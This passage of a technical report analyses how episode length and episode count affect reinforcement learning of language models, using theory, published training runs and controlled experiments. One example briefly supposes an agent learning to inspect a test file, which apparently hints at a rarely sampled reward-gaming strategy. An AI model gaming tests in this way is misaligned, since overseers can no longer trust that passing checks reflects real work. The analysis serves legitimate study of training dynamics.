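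The figure of 138 assumes that every update pushes in the right direction, which is easier in theory than in practice. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* models GRPO as a smooth shift in the log-odds of strategies, but in the limit of unlimited samples. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, makes a stronger idealisation, in which each iteration finds the best possible policy for the current objective. With a fixed reference copy, he obtains

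*new log-odds = reference log-odds + 1 ÷ (β√(P(1 − P) + ε))*

where *P* is the success probability before the iteration, *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference copy and *ε* is a small constant. The formula always starts from the reference, so the gains don't simply add up from one iteration to the next. With *β* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.00001, both values from Mroueh's paper, a one-in-a-million success gains about 3,000 nats and becomes almost certain in a single iteration (own arithmetic). The result is so extreme because the calculation averages over every possible response, including those that no real batch would contain.

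In this theory, a success probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Mroueh compared the theory with a small Qwen model trained on GSM8K, estimating the success rate on each question from 50 samples. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, but the rate hardly changed on questions that started at zero. A response with a 1% chance would be missing from 50 samples about 60% of the time (own arithmetic), so some of those questions may have had a small but nonzero success probability.

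With 512 episodes per step, the size DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, a one-in-a-million strategy initially appears in only about one of every 2,000 updates. If each appearance adds 0.1 nats and nothing else changes the probability, reaching even odds takes about 10.5 million episodes, compared with about 71,000 if every update made the same gain. Over the 5.3 million episodes reported for R1-Zero, the strategy would appear about seven times and its probability would rise to only two in a million. If each appearance added a full nat, about 1.6 million episodes would be enough to reach even odds (own arithmetic). How much the model learns from one success can therefore matter more than a severalfold change in the number of episodes.

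Developers can't raise that amount at will. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025) derives a threshold update size above which performance collapses. The threshold depends on response length and success rate. According to the paper, this explains why adjusting updates for length makes training more stable.

Generalisation could make the 138-update figure realistic after all. Because behaviours share the same weights, rewarding a common one can also make a related rare one more likely. An agent rewarded for inspecting unfamiliar files might become more willing to inspect the test file, even if no episode in the batch did so. If the more common behaviour occurs in 1% of episodes, a step of 512 episodes contains about five examples (own arithmetic). The rare strategy could then become steadily more likely before it has earned any reward itself.

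The probability can also fall between finds. Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen even to the best response. They analyze REINFORCE, the basic method behind GRPO, using exact calculations instead of samples, so sampling noise doesn't cause the fall. In their example, the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal response. During training, the probability of that response becomes exponentially small while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many updates. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a toy example of a similar effect, in which training first reinforces likely but mediocre actions and overlooks better ones that start out rare. Longer training may reach the rare actions once the likely ones have stopped improving.

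Huang and colleagues analyse one remedy, which is to replace the reference copy regularly with the latest policy, as DeepSeek-AI did. Each stage then needs only a small improvement near the current reference. For a simplified class of models with fixed pre-trained features, they prove that the number of samples and updates needed by several algorithms of this kind depends on how often the base model produces optimal responses. This protects strategies that the base model already samples reasonably often, but does much less for a one-in-a-million strategy.

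Reinforcing a rare strategy takes many updates, and long episodes allow fewer of them. Counting how often the strategy is found doesn't capture this disadvantage. In batches of 512, a million short episodes allow about 1,950 updates, while ten thousand long ones allow about 20. If each update raises the strategy's log-odds by 0.1 nats, 20 updates multiply its odds by about seven, so a strategy that starts at one in ten thousand is still below one in a thousand at the end (own arithmetic). The long-episode run could use smaller batches, but its updates would then be noisier.

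Cheng and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a policy trained on a single problem. Averaging over more episodes reduces the noise in an update but doesn't change its expected direction. After *t* updates with *n* episodes each, the remaining error is at most about *A*/(*nt*) + *B*/*t*, with constants *A* and *B*, where *B* is much smaller. More episodes per update reduce only the first term, while more updates reduce both, so for a fixed total number of episodes, more updates are better in theory. In their experiments on many problems, however, larger groups of episodes per problem worked better at high compute, which they attribute to interference between problems.

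### Whether longer horizons need more episodes

Theorists have separately studied how many episodes a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy, and whether that number has to grow with the horizon *H*, the number of steps in an episode. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, noted that long horizons are reputed to be very hard, yet the best results at the time showed almost no dependence on *H*. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty.

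Li, Wang and Yang (2021) explain in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* that the assumption at issue was the cap on reward. Most earlier work capped each step's reward at 1/*H*, so no single step could matter much. Jiang and Agarwal proposed capping only the episode's total reward, which allows all of it to come at once, as it does in most language-model training. They conjectured that the number of episodes would then have to grow as a power of *H*, even in an environment with only a few states and actions.

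The conjecture was wrong. Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, showed that the main term in the learner's losses doesn't depend on the horizon, although smaller terms still did. Later algorithms reduced the dependence to powers of log *H*. This holds even when the learner explores without any reward and can then compute a good policy for any reward function, as in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Li and colleagues removed *H* altogether, but their number of episodes grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, replaced the exponential with a bound of about *S*⁹*A*³ ÷ *ε*², ignoring logarithms, for *S* states, *A* actions and a policy within *ε* of the best. For 10 states, 5 actions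 and *ε* = 0.1, this comes to more than ten trillion episodes (own arithmetic). That is a worst-case guarantee, and a good learner would normally need far fewer.

Longer episodes can be harmless because they also provide more data. In a small environment, the learner keeps returning to the same states, and each visit gives it another observation of what an action does. But each episode still takes *H* steps, so compute grows with *H* even if the number of episodes stays constant. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs a number of interactions at least proportional to *H*.

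These proofs assume that the environment follows the same rules at every step. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the rules can differ from step to step, the learner's total loss must include an extra factor of √*H*. By the usual conversion, the number of episodes needed then grows in proportion to *H* (own arithmetic).

Language models fit the assumptions badly. A model's next token can depend on everything in its context, so the simplest translation treats every different history as a new state. With two options at each of 1,000 decision points, there are about 10³⁰¹ complete histories (own arithmetic). A bound that depends on the number of states therefore still depends on the horizon, because the number of states grows with it. The learners in these proofs also plan their exploration, for example by seeking out actions they have rarely tried, whereas ordinary GRPO samples from its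 current policy. Finally, these learners start with no knowledge of how the environment behaves, while a language model starts with a strong prior that can make a strategy far more or far less likely than chance.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting is closer to language models, because the model generates text token by token and training starts from a base model. Their exponential worst case is also far more pessimistic, but it assumes one correct response per prompt, and most coding tasks have many. The gap between the two sets of results comes largely from how much a learner can reuse what it has learned. If an agent's hundredth failed test is similar enough to its first for the same lesson to apply, a long episode contains repeated practice, as in the small environments. If every failure needs its own response, a longer episode mostly gives the agent more to get right.

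## What published training runs record

The formulas in the previous section require both the number of episodes and their length, and few developers publish both. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the exact number of episodes for R1-Zero but shows their average length only as a curve. Pu and colleagues published totals from the logs of CANOPY, their recipe for training agents in simulated everyday apps. *QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's system for training on agent tasks that take hours, and a run that used it to train a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters. In a 2025 article on how far reasoning models could scale, Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in the short RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

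| Run | Episodes | Mean tokens per episode | Tokens counted | Total tokens | Turns per episode | Updates | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, first 8,000 steps | 4.1 million | about 4,750 | generated | about 19 billion | 1 | 8,000 | — |
| R1-Zero, whole run | 5.3 million | — | generated | at most 211 billion | 1 | 10,400 | — |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 46,080 | about 10,000 | generated | about 460 million | 1 | 90 | — |
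| CANOPY, everyday apps | 259,200 | 13,396 | prompt and response | 3.47 billion | 42.5 | 90 | 42 |
| CANOPY, software repair | 266,240 | limit of 36,864 | response | at most 9.8 billion | at most 80 | 260 | — |
| Qwen 3.8 2.4T | 24,576 | about 700,000 | input and output | about 17 billion | hundreds | 48 | 75 |

CANOPY's total of 3.47 billion tokens comes from its logs, and the Phi-4-reasoning total comes from Epoch AI. The other totals are this report's calculations from the published settings.

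The estimate of 19 billion tokens for R1-Zero's first 8,000 steps is rough. It assumes that average episode length rose in a straight line between Ord's two readings of the published curve, from about 500 tokens at the start to 9,000 at step 8,000, which gives an average of 4,750. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit on an episode from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the average length and the model's performance jumped. The run continued for another 2,200 steps, which the estimate excludes. If every episode had reached its limit, the whole run would have produced 211 billion tokens (own arithmetic).

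Epoch AI's article estimates that the RL training of DeepSeek-R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, generated about 2 trillion tokens, which is almost certainly too high. R1's first RL stage used 512 episodes per update, as R1-Zero did, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per episode. At those settings, 2 trillion tokens would have taken at least 119,000 updates (own arithmetic), but R1-Zero's whole run had 10,400 and R1's second stage had 1,700.

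CANOPY's average of 10,979 response tokens probably includes the apps' replies as well as the agent's writing. Together with the average prompt of 2,417 tokens, it accounts for all 3.47 billion tokens the run processed (own arithmetic), so no tokens remain for replies counted separately. The average turn, including the reply, was therefore only about 260 tokens long.

The runs also differ in how often they repeated each task. CANOPY's app run had 90 tasks and sampled each one 2,880 times. R1-Zero sampled each of its questions about 26 times, and CANOPY's software-repair run sampled each of its 5,639 tasks about 47 times (own arithmetic). The two CANOPY runs had nearly the same number of episodes, but the software-repair run put its policy in far more varied situations.

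### Similar token totals, 167 times fewer episodes

R1-Zero's first 8,000 steps and the Qwen run used similar numbers of tokens, about 19 billion and 17 billion. R1-Zero's tokens came from 4.1 million episodes, 167 times as many as the Qwen run's 24,576 (own arithmetic). Both runs used 16 episodes for each of 32 tasks per update, so R1-Zero also made 167 times as many updates. Over the Qwen run's 48 updates, the model's score on NL2RepoBench, where an agent builds a software repository from a written specification, rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

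The token counts aren't fully comparable because R1-Zero's total covers only tokens the policy generated, while the Qwen total also covers tokens it read, such as files and test results. Wang and colleagues plot the distributions of generated tokens, tool calls and branches per episode for a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 122B, but give no averages. If the larger model generated a tenth of its 700,000 tokens per episode, it would have generated about 1.7 billion tokens in total, an eleventh of R1-Zero's total. Its episodes, at 70,000 generated tokens each, would still be about 15 times as long as R1-Zero's (own arithmetic).

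It is also unclear whether the 700,000 tokens include repeated text. An agent's context is sent to the model again at every call. The paper counts it each time in its general description of long tasks, but counts shared text only once in its plots. The 700,000 figure probably counts it once. In one episode that the paper examines closely, the agent called the model 636 times. If repeats were included, 700,000 tokens spread over that many calls would average only about 1,100 per call (own arithmetic), far too few for an agent that fills its context window and has to summarise the contents.

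Equal token totals don't imply equal compute either, because the compute for each token depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses to process it. Wang and colleagues don't give that number for their model. The two models were also very different at the start of training. R1-Zero began as a base model that had only been pre-trained, whereas the Qwen model could already build parts of working repositories.

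The Qwen run needed only 48 updates to demonstrate a faster training system. A developer's full programme is much larger. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes successive RL runs, each starting from a merger of models from earlier runs, followed by a stage that trains a single model to imitate more than 40 teacher models. A programme like this could include millions of episodes even if each run had only tens of thousands.

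With these reservations, the comparison suggests that a developer that moves from single questions to whole software projects can use a similar number of tokens on a tiny fraction of the episodes. It doesn't show that developers have reduced the total number of episodes they run.

### One episode, several training samples

An R1-Zero episode is one continuous text, but an episode in the Qwen run can split into several. One cause is compaction: when the agent's context window fills up, the harness (the program that runs the agent and passes its messages to the model) replaces the history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The agent can also give part of the task to a sub-agent, which works in a separate context with its own instructions. Joining all this text together would train the model on outputs paired with contexts it wasn't given when it produced them. Wang and colleagues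 instead store each episode as a tree and extract separate paths through it for training.

In the episode with 636 model calls, the agent had to write a Python analytics library with nine packages. The tree had ten paths, with two working paths and one summary from the main agent and six working paths and one summary from its sub-agents. The main agent requested four sub-agents at once, but the harness allowed only two at a time. An interruption later ended the first attempt at one of the packages. A test run then showed 259 tests passing, but a separate check did not find four of the packages, and the main agent launched a second attempt. If each package had been a separate task, the two attempts would have been separate episodes with separate rewards.

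All ten paths share one reward, so they count as one episode. By default, the system trains on at most five paths per episode, choosing the main agent's paths first. It counts shared text once and averages over the selected tokens within each episode, so branching more doesn't increase an agent's influence on the update. The 24,576 episodes could yield up to 122,880 training samples, but no more than 24,576 rewards (own arithmetic). A report that counts training samples could therefore give a figure five times as high as one that counts episodes in the same run.

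Because the system trains on at most five paths per episode, it may leave out one in which a sub-agent found an unusual strategy that earned the whole episode a high reward. That strategy then gets no direct reinforcement. In tests over 42 updates with the smaller model, training on five paths per episode scored as well as training on all of them, while training on one scored lower. Those tests measured overall performance, which might not drop if the selection left out a few rare strategies.

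In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) split episodes in a similar way. They trained agents that search the web and write research reports. They cut each episode wherever the system condensed its history, then trained on the resulting pieces, which they call sessions.

### How long episodes limit the number of updates

GRPO compares the episodes in a group, so it has to wait for the slowest one. With Qwen 3.6 122B, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 1.93 hours per episode, but 2.96 hours for the slowest episode in a group of 16. The larger model took longer. Among the groups with complete timing data, 61% needed at least four hours. An episode that runs out of time can still contribute to training, because the agent can receive a score for the work it completed.

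The wait is longest in synchronous training, where every episode in a batch must finish before the update. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WAR*, explain that a few long episodes can leave most of the processors idle. They cite an earlier finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times as long as the median. They add that contexts in agent training commonly grow to between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and that storing the model's intermediate results for them takes up memory that could serve other episodes. Their improvements to scheduling and text generation raised throughput by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, which is small compared with a hundredfold increase in length.

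The Qwen run made one update every 94 minutes on average. At that pace, the 8,000 updates in the R1-Zero comparison would take about 17 months. CANOPY made an update every 28 minutes and would need about five months for the same number (own arithmetic). More processors let a developer run more episodes at once, but they do much less to shorten each one, because each step depends on the one before. Long episodes therefore limit the number of updates more than they limit the number of episodes.

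In the earlier example, each update adds 0.1 nats to a rare strategy's log-odds. At that rate, the Qwen run's 48 updates would raise a strategy's probability from one in a million to only about one in 8,000 (own arithmetic). Adding episodes to each update wouldn't by itself change this result.

Asynchronous training relaxes the limit by letting updates continue while slow episodes are running. Wang and colleagues also move processors between generation and training as demand changes. Their system completed the 48 updates in 75 hours, compared with 135 hours for an asynchronous system with fixed pools of processors and 91 hours for one that switched all its processors at once.

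Asynchronous training also makes the data harder to interpret. In the system that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes, one version of the weights can start an episode and a later version can finish it, so the episode no longer comes from a single policy. Average episode length can also change because of the scheduling system as well as what the policy has learned. Short episodes finish first and dominate the early batches, which DeepSeek-AI partly counters by discarding some of them. An earlier report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), notes that short responses are also more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting the unfinished ones from scratch would push the model towards shorter responses. DeepSeek-AI instead saves each token as the model generates it and resumes from there.

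### RL compute at the leading developers

The best-known growth figure, the tenfold rise from o1 to o3, comes from a chart that OpenAI showed when it announced o3. The two models' releases were only four months apart. OpenAI didn't specify whether the chart showed RL compute or all training compute. Epoch AI argued that it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25% on AIME, which would be unlikely if the axis included pre-training.

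Epoch AI predicted in its article that this pace couldn't last. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the compute of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that all companies were still spending little on RL but were working to raise that to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

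The increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 fits the first part of the forecast. If Ord's interpretation of xAI's chart is right, xAI's RL compute had caught up with its pre-training compute by the end of 2025. The forecast would then imply that RL compute grows about fourfold a year in 2026. If compute per token stayed constant, the number of episodes would keep rising unless their average length grew at least as fast as RL compute (own arithmetic).

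The evidence for 2026 is indirect. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that a single cluster managed hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated computing environments where an agent can run programs) at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the next round of training increased demand to millions. Both reports describe the RL methods at length but don't give the total number of episodes or tokens.

It is hard to infer the number of attempts from OpenAI's tenfold increase without knowing episode lengths. Epoch AI also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures training compute, or how much compute it used for experiments before the main run. A model's performance doesn't show how much RL compute it used, either. Phi-4-reasoning did well on benchmarks even though its RL stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pre-training, because it had first learned from reasoning examples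 that o3-mini produced.

### Why longer episodes need not mean fewer

Developers control episode length partly through length penalties. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, each with a different length penalty and context window. The "Max" mode had a longer context and a weaker penalty than the "High" mode. Episodes therefore don't have to lengthen as they did in R1-Zero, which had no length penalty. Average length in a newer run may depend largely on the mix of effort levels the developer chooses.

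*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* replaces the three levels with a number *b* between 1 and 100, which the model sees in its instructions. A response with *ℓ* reasoning tokens loses some reward:

*penalty = min(C, k(b) × ℓ ÷ L)*

where *C* is the largest allowed deduction and *L* is a reference length. The coefficient *k(b)* falls exponentially as the requested effort rises:

*k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) ÷ τ)*

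Here *k₀* is the coefficient at *b_min*, the lowest effort level used in training. Each time the effort level rises by *τ*, the coefficient falls to about 37% of its previous value. The algorithm compares responses only with others at the same effort level, so it doesn't compare a brief low-effort response with a long high-effort one.

Raising the finished model's effort from 25 to 100 produced about 2.5 times as many output tokens. The share of tasks it resolved on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%. The last part of that increase improved results little but made agent episodes 1.6 to 1.8 times as long. These lengths are from testing, but they suggest a developer could shorten training episodes considerably without losing much performance on most tasks.

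Episodes can also get shorter as a policy improves. Pu and colleagues found that generation took up less of each training step over time because their agent's episodes became shorter. A likely reason is that a more skilled agent has fewer of its own mistakes to repair. The recipe had no length penalty, and its length limit affected only 0.18% of episodes on average, so the limit can't explain much of the decline. By contrast, R1-Zero's policy wrote more as it improved on mathematics and coding problems. The sign of *k* in the earlier power law may therefore depend on the kind of task.

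The main reason to doubt that episodes are becoming scarcer is that total compute is growing. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ operations for RL, which Epoch AI's 2025 article treated as roughly the minimum for the largest training runs of the time. Suppose the model also uses 49 billion parameters per token, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and each token takes eight operations per active parameter. If every episode has 700,000 tokens, that compute is enough for about 360 million episodes, nearly 70 times as many as in R1-Zero's run (own arithmetic, ignoring attention). Episodes would have to average almost 50 million tokens for their number to fall to R1-Zero's level.

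Leaving attention out of compute estimates is more reasonable for some recent designs than it used to be. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that extending the model's context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the compute for generating a token by only a quarter, counting low-precision operations as fractions of a full one. Episode counts for such a model should therefore stay close to the constant-compute column of the earlier table, even at lengths where ordinary full attention would account for most of the compute.

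The sandbox figures also suggest large numbers of episodes. DeepSeek-AI uses two containers per episode, one for the agent's tools and one for the program that manages the episode, so a million sandboxes might support 500,000 episodes at once. At two hours each, 5.3 million episodes, as many as in R1-Zero's whole run, would finish in less than a day (own arithmetic). This is an upper estimate, since evaluations also use sandboxes and demand may not stay at its peak. At a tenth of that rate, the same number of episodes would take about nine days.

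DeepSeek-AI also increased both episode length and the amount of RL training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that performance on coding tasks kept improving with more RL steps, and that extending the maximum context to a million tokens brought further gains on the longest tasks. When a developer's compute budget is growing quickly, the number of episodes may keep rising as episodes get longer, though more slowly.

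### Cause and effect

R1-Zero comes closest to a test of episode length, because DeepSeek-AI raised the limit partway through the run. DeepSeek-AI attributes the jumps in length and performance to the new limit, and the timing makes this plausible. Episodes averaged about 9,000 tokens, so no more than 27% can have reached the old limit of 32,768 (own arithmetic), but those may have included many attempts at hard problems that the policy could complete under the new limit. No parallel run kept the old limit, so the size of the effect is unknown. The jump in performance also doesn't show whether the policy found new methods or just had room to finish with methods it already used.

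Comparisons between runs are weaker still. R1-Zero and the Qwen run differ in model, task, reward and algorithm as well as episode length, and any of these could affect how often a new strategy appears. The choice of published runs may also exaggerate the contrast. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that take hours because they wanted to test a system for very long tasks. Their run is good evidence that training on such episodes works, but weak evidence of how common they are in a typical developer's training.

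Even a complete log of episodes and tokens wouldn't show how many different strategies the policy tried. To separate the effects of episode length and episode count, researchers need to vary one while holding the model, tasks and total compute fixed, and examine the policy's behavior as well as its scores.

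## Controlled experiments on longer and more episodes

Several research groups have varied episode length or episode count while keeping the model and tasks the same. Most of the length experiments change only the maximum episode length, so the actual length still depends on the policy. Almost all of them judge the result by test scores, which can rise without any new kind of behaviour.

### Raising the length limit

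Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on runs that mostly changed one part of an RL recipe at a time. The standard run of their final recipe, ScaleRL, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. It had a limit of about 14,000 generated tokens per episode, 768 episodes per update and 16 episodes per problem. To compare runs, they measured the pass rate *R* on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted it to an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of compute *C*:

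**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)**

*R₀* is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling the run approaches with unlimited compute. *C_mid* is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a run starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, a halfway point of 2,500 GPU-hours and a *B* of 2. It reaches 40% after 2,500 GPU-hours, 52% after 5,000 and about 58% after 10,000 (own arithmetic).

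The ceiling is an extrapolation, so it is only as reliable as the fit. The researchers fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. The sigmoid put the ceiling at a 64.5% pass rate, while a power law fitted to the same data predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. They estimated a margin of error of 0.02 for the ceiling from three repeats of the standard run.

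| Run | Ceiling *A* | Halfway point *C_mid* (GPU-hours) | Steepness *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Limit of 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 2,048 episodes per update | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| 512 episodes per update | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| 8 episodes per problem | 0.585 | 2,542 | 2.44 |
| 24 episodes per problem | 0.590 | 3,054 | 2.22 |
| 32 episodes per problem | 0.595 | 2,936 | 2.07 |

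Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens lifted the ceiling by 3.5 percentage points, but the run needed 4.4 times as much compute to get halfway to its ceiling. For any starting pass rate between 0 and 40%, the two fitted curves cross somewhere between 28,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours (own arithmetic). Before they cross, the shorter limit gives the better model.

This is already a rough comparison of longer episodes with more episodes, because a run with longer episodes completes fewer of them in the same number of GPU-hours. Many short episodes did better at small budgets, but at large budgets, fewer and longer episodes did better on both the held-out problems and a separate benchmark.

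However, increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 episodes had almost the same effect as allowing longer ones. The ceiling rose to the same 64.5%, and the halfway point came roughly as late. But Khatri and colleagues mention that average responses also became longer in the run with the larger batch, so some of its gain may have come from length.

Both changes are small compared with the effect of using a bigger model. With the same recipe, Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, had a ceiling of 71%.

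The scores are weak evidence about exploration. The researchers tracked entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell along nearly the same path, update by update, with 768 and 2,048 episodes per batch, even though the larger batch produced much better results on other benchmarks. A higher ceiling therefore doesn't require a policy that samples more randomly. Finding out whether the better policy used different methods or just made fewer mistakes would require examining its solutions.

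### Limits on length and diversity

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the length limit for coding models and measured both accuracy and diversity. Longer limits led to higher final accuracy, longer responses and more varied output. Tight limits at the start of training reduced length and diversity, and these effects lasted after the researchers relaxed the limit. The effects were worse when the initial limit was tighter or stayed in place longer. Past a certain amount of training, the models hardly recovered.

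A plausible reason is that an episode cut off before it produces a working program usually earns no reward. The algorithm then lowers the probability of everything in it, including an approach that would have worked in a longer episode. If the policy stops sampling that approach, raising the length limit later doesn't bring it back.

The same paper also has evidence that length and diversity can move in opposite directions. The researchers ignored some of the episodes that hit the length limit, so the policy wasn't penalized for those. The more of these episodes they ignored, the faster responses lengthened, but diversity also fell faster and settled at a lower level.

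Li and colleagues define diversity as the share of four-token sequences that are distinct across eight responses to the same problem. This measures wording, so two programs that use the same algorithm with different variable names would count as diverse, while two different algorithms written in a similar style might not. Longer texts also tend to contain more repetition, which lowers the ratio. The higher diversity under longer limits is therefore more impressive, but some of the fall in the second experiment could be a side effect of longer responses.

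An agent can get part of the benefit of longer episodes without training on them. Pu and colleagues trained their app-using agent with limits of 50 turns and about 32,000 response tokens, then tested it with 100 turns and 61,000 tokens. Its average success rate rose from 79.5% to 83.2% on the normal test set and from 54.6% to 66.1% on a harder one that includes unfamiliar apps. They also changed the sampling settings when they raised the limits, so the larger limits may not account for the whole gain. Still, the agent evidently had useful behaviour that it could not finish within its training limits.

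### A limit is not an average

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the longer limit was 2.3 times the shorter one (own arithmetic), but average episode length may have grown by much less. Their system also controlled episode length. In the standard run, it interrupted long reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with a phrase telling the model that time was up, and the model then wrote its answer. Fewer than 5% of episodes were truncated during most of that run. That figure probably leaves out interrupted episodes that the model finished properly, so it doesn't show how often the limit affected the reasoning.

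The gap between limit and average is easier to see in Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, who trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions using web searches and images. They raised the limit on tool use in stages:

| Training steps | Limit on tool-use turns |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25 |
| 6–15 | 50 |
| 16–25 | 75 |

The limit tripled, but the average number of tool calls rose by only about half (own arithmetic), from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five. Treating the limit as the episode length would overestimate the growth by a factor of two.

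The time spent generating episodes also rose by less than the limit, from an average of 14.8 minutes per step during the first stage to 25.3 minutes afterwards, with a peak of 36.2. Each step used 512 episodes, so the 25 steps leading to the final model used 12,800 (own arithmetic).

Tai and colleagues argue that a weak policy wastes a large allowance because it keeps going long after it has lost the right direction. In their logs, failed episodes used more tool calls on average than successful ones at every step, which fits this account. The pattern shows that many of the additional tokens in long episodes go into attempts that earn little or no reward, but it doesn't show that extra turns cause failure, since an agent that can't find the answer will keep searching.

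The evidence for raising the limit gradually is weaker. In a comparison run that allowed 75 turns from the start, early test scores were about the same as with 25 turns, and later scores fell. But that run also kept training the agent to imitate a stronger teacher model, which the main run stopped doing after five steps. Scores also fell in a run with a 25-turn limit and ten steps of imitation, so the imitation alone could explain the decline.

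The main run's final improvement also can't be attributed to the schedule alone. The last validation score was 42.3% in a test that allowed 75 turns, but the reported score with 50 turns was 35.7%. The researchers had also restarted training from step 20, with a stronger entropy reward and a lower learning rate, after the policy became too predictable. The result does show that the whole recipe can train a capable agent.

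Starting with a short limit seems to contradict the lasting damage that Li and colleagues found, but the results may differ because of how often the limit cut episodes short. A 25-turn limit leaves plenty of room for an agent that averages 14 tool calls, and it applied for only five steps. A coding model that keeps reaching its limit is steadily trained to write less. The share of episodes that a limit cuts short, and how long this continues during training, may therefore matter more than the limit itself.

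### More episodes for each problem

Cheng and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on episode count, using about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours and three base models from the Qwen and Llama families. They measure compute as the total number of episodes, which is the number of problems per batch times the episodes per problem (*n*) times the number of updates. With a fixed total, more episodes per problem mean fewer problems per batch or fewer updates. For example, with 32 problems per batch, a million episodes allow about 3,900 updates at 8 episodes per problem, but only 61 at 512 (own arithmetic).

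The researchers trained models with many combinations of settings, with *n* ranging from 8 to 2,048. For each budget, they found the *n* that gave the highest score on held-out problems. Models trained with small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, so the best *n* rose with the budget, but it eventually stopped rising. With 32 problems per batch, groups of 512 were best at the highest budgets on the easier problems, and groups of 2,048 gave no further improvement.

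One reason for the limit is that more attempts at the same problems can't replace new problems. When the researchers cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size stopped increasing at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. The general pattern also appeared with two other training algorithms, although the exact values depended on the model and the data.

### Easy and hard problems

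The base model solved problems in the easy set in 30–60% of attempts and problems in the hard set in at most 6.25%. For the average score, the best group size levelled off at a lower value on the hard set, although rarer successes might seem to call for larger groups. Cheng and colleagues explain that very large groups use many episodes on problems that still produce no success, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems where the model is already making progress.

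The researchers sampled four responses per problem and recorded two scores. *Best@4*, the share of problems with at least one correct response, measures coverage. *Worst@4*, the share with all four correct, measures reliability. Larger groups mainly improved reliability on easy problems and coverage on hard ones.

Coverage is more relevant to low-prior strategies, so the hardest problems are the most informative. The team selected problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts. On these problems, larger groups raised best@4 at high budgets, but worst@4 was highest with groups of 64, and groups of 256 could do worse. A developer who optimises for average score might therefore choose a smaller group than one who wants to solve the widest range of problems.

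Failing a problem 128 times doesn't show that correct solutions are extremely rare, since a response with a 1% chance per attempt would still fail to appear in 128 attempts about 28% of the time (own arithmetic). Solving such a problem also doesn't require a new strategy, since the model may have carried out a familiar method without its usual mistake. The results are good evidence that more attempts per problem can widen coverage, but weaker evidence about one-in-a-million strategies.

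### Exploration or less noise

Larger groups could help for several reasons. They contain more attempts, and they also give a better estimate of the group's average reward, the baseline against which GRPO judges each episode. Cheng and colleagues tested the second explanation with 128 problems per batch and three kinds of run:

| Episodes used for the baseline | Episodes used for the update | Result |
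|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | best |
| 256 | 64 | about the same as the smaller group |
| 64 | 64 | lower than the full group |

The middle run generated 256 episodes per problem, used all of them to calculate the baseline, and trained on a random 64. It did no better than a run with an ordinary group of 64, so a more accurate baseline can't explain much of the benefit. The researchers conclude that the gain comes mainly from broader exploration.

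The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Training on 256 episodes instead of 64 also makes each update less noisy, whether or not the extra episodes contain anything unusual. Under the researchers' general rule of raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a batch four times as large would also have twice the learning rate (own arithmetic). The experiment rules out the baseline as the main cause, but exploration, steadier updates and larger steps all remain possible explanations.

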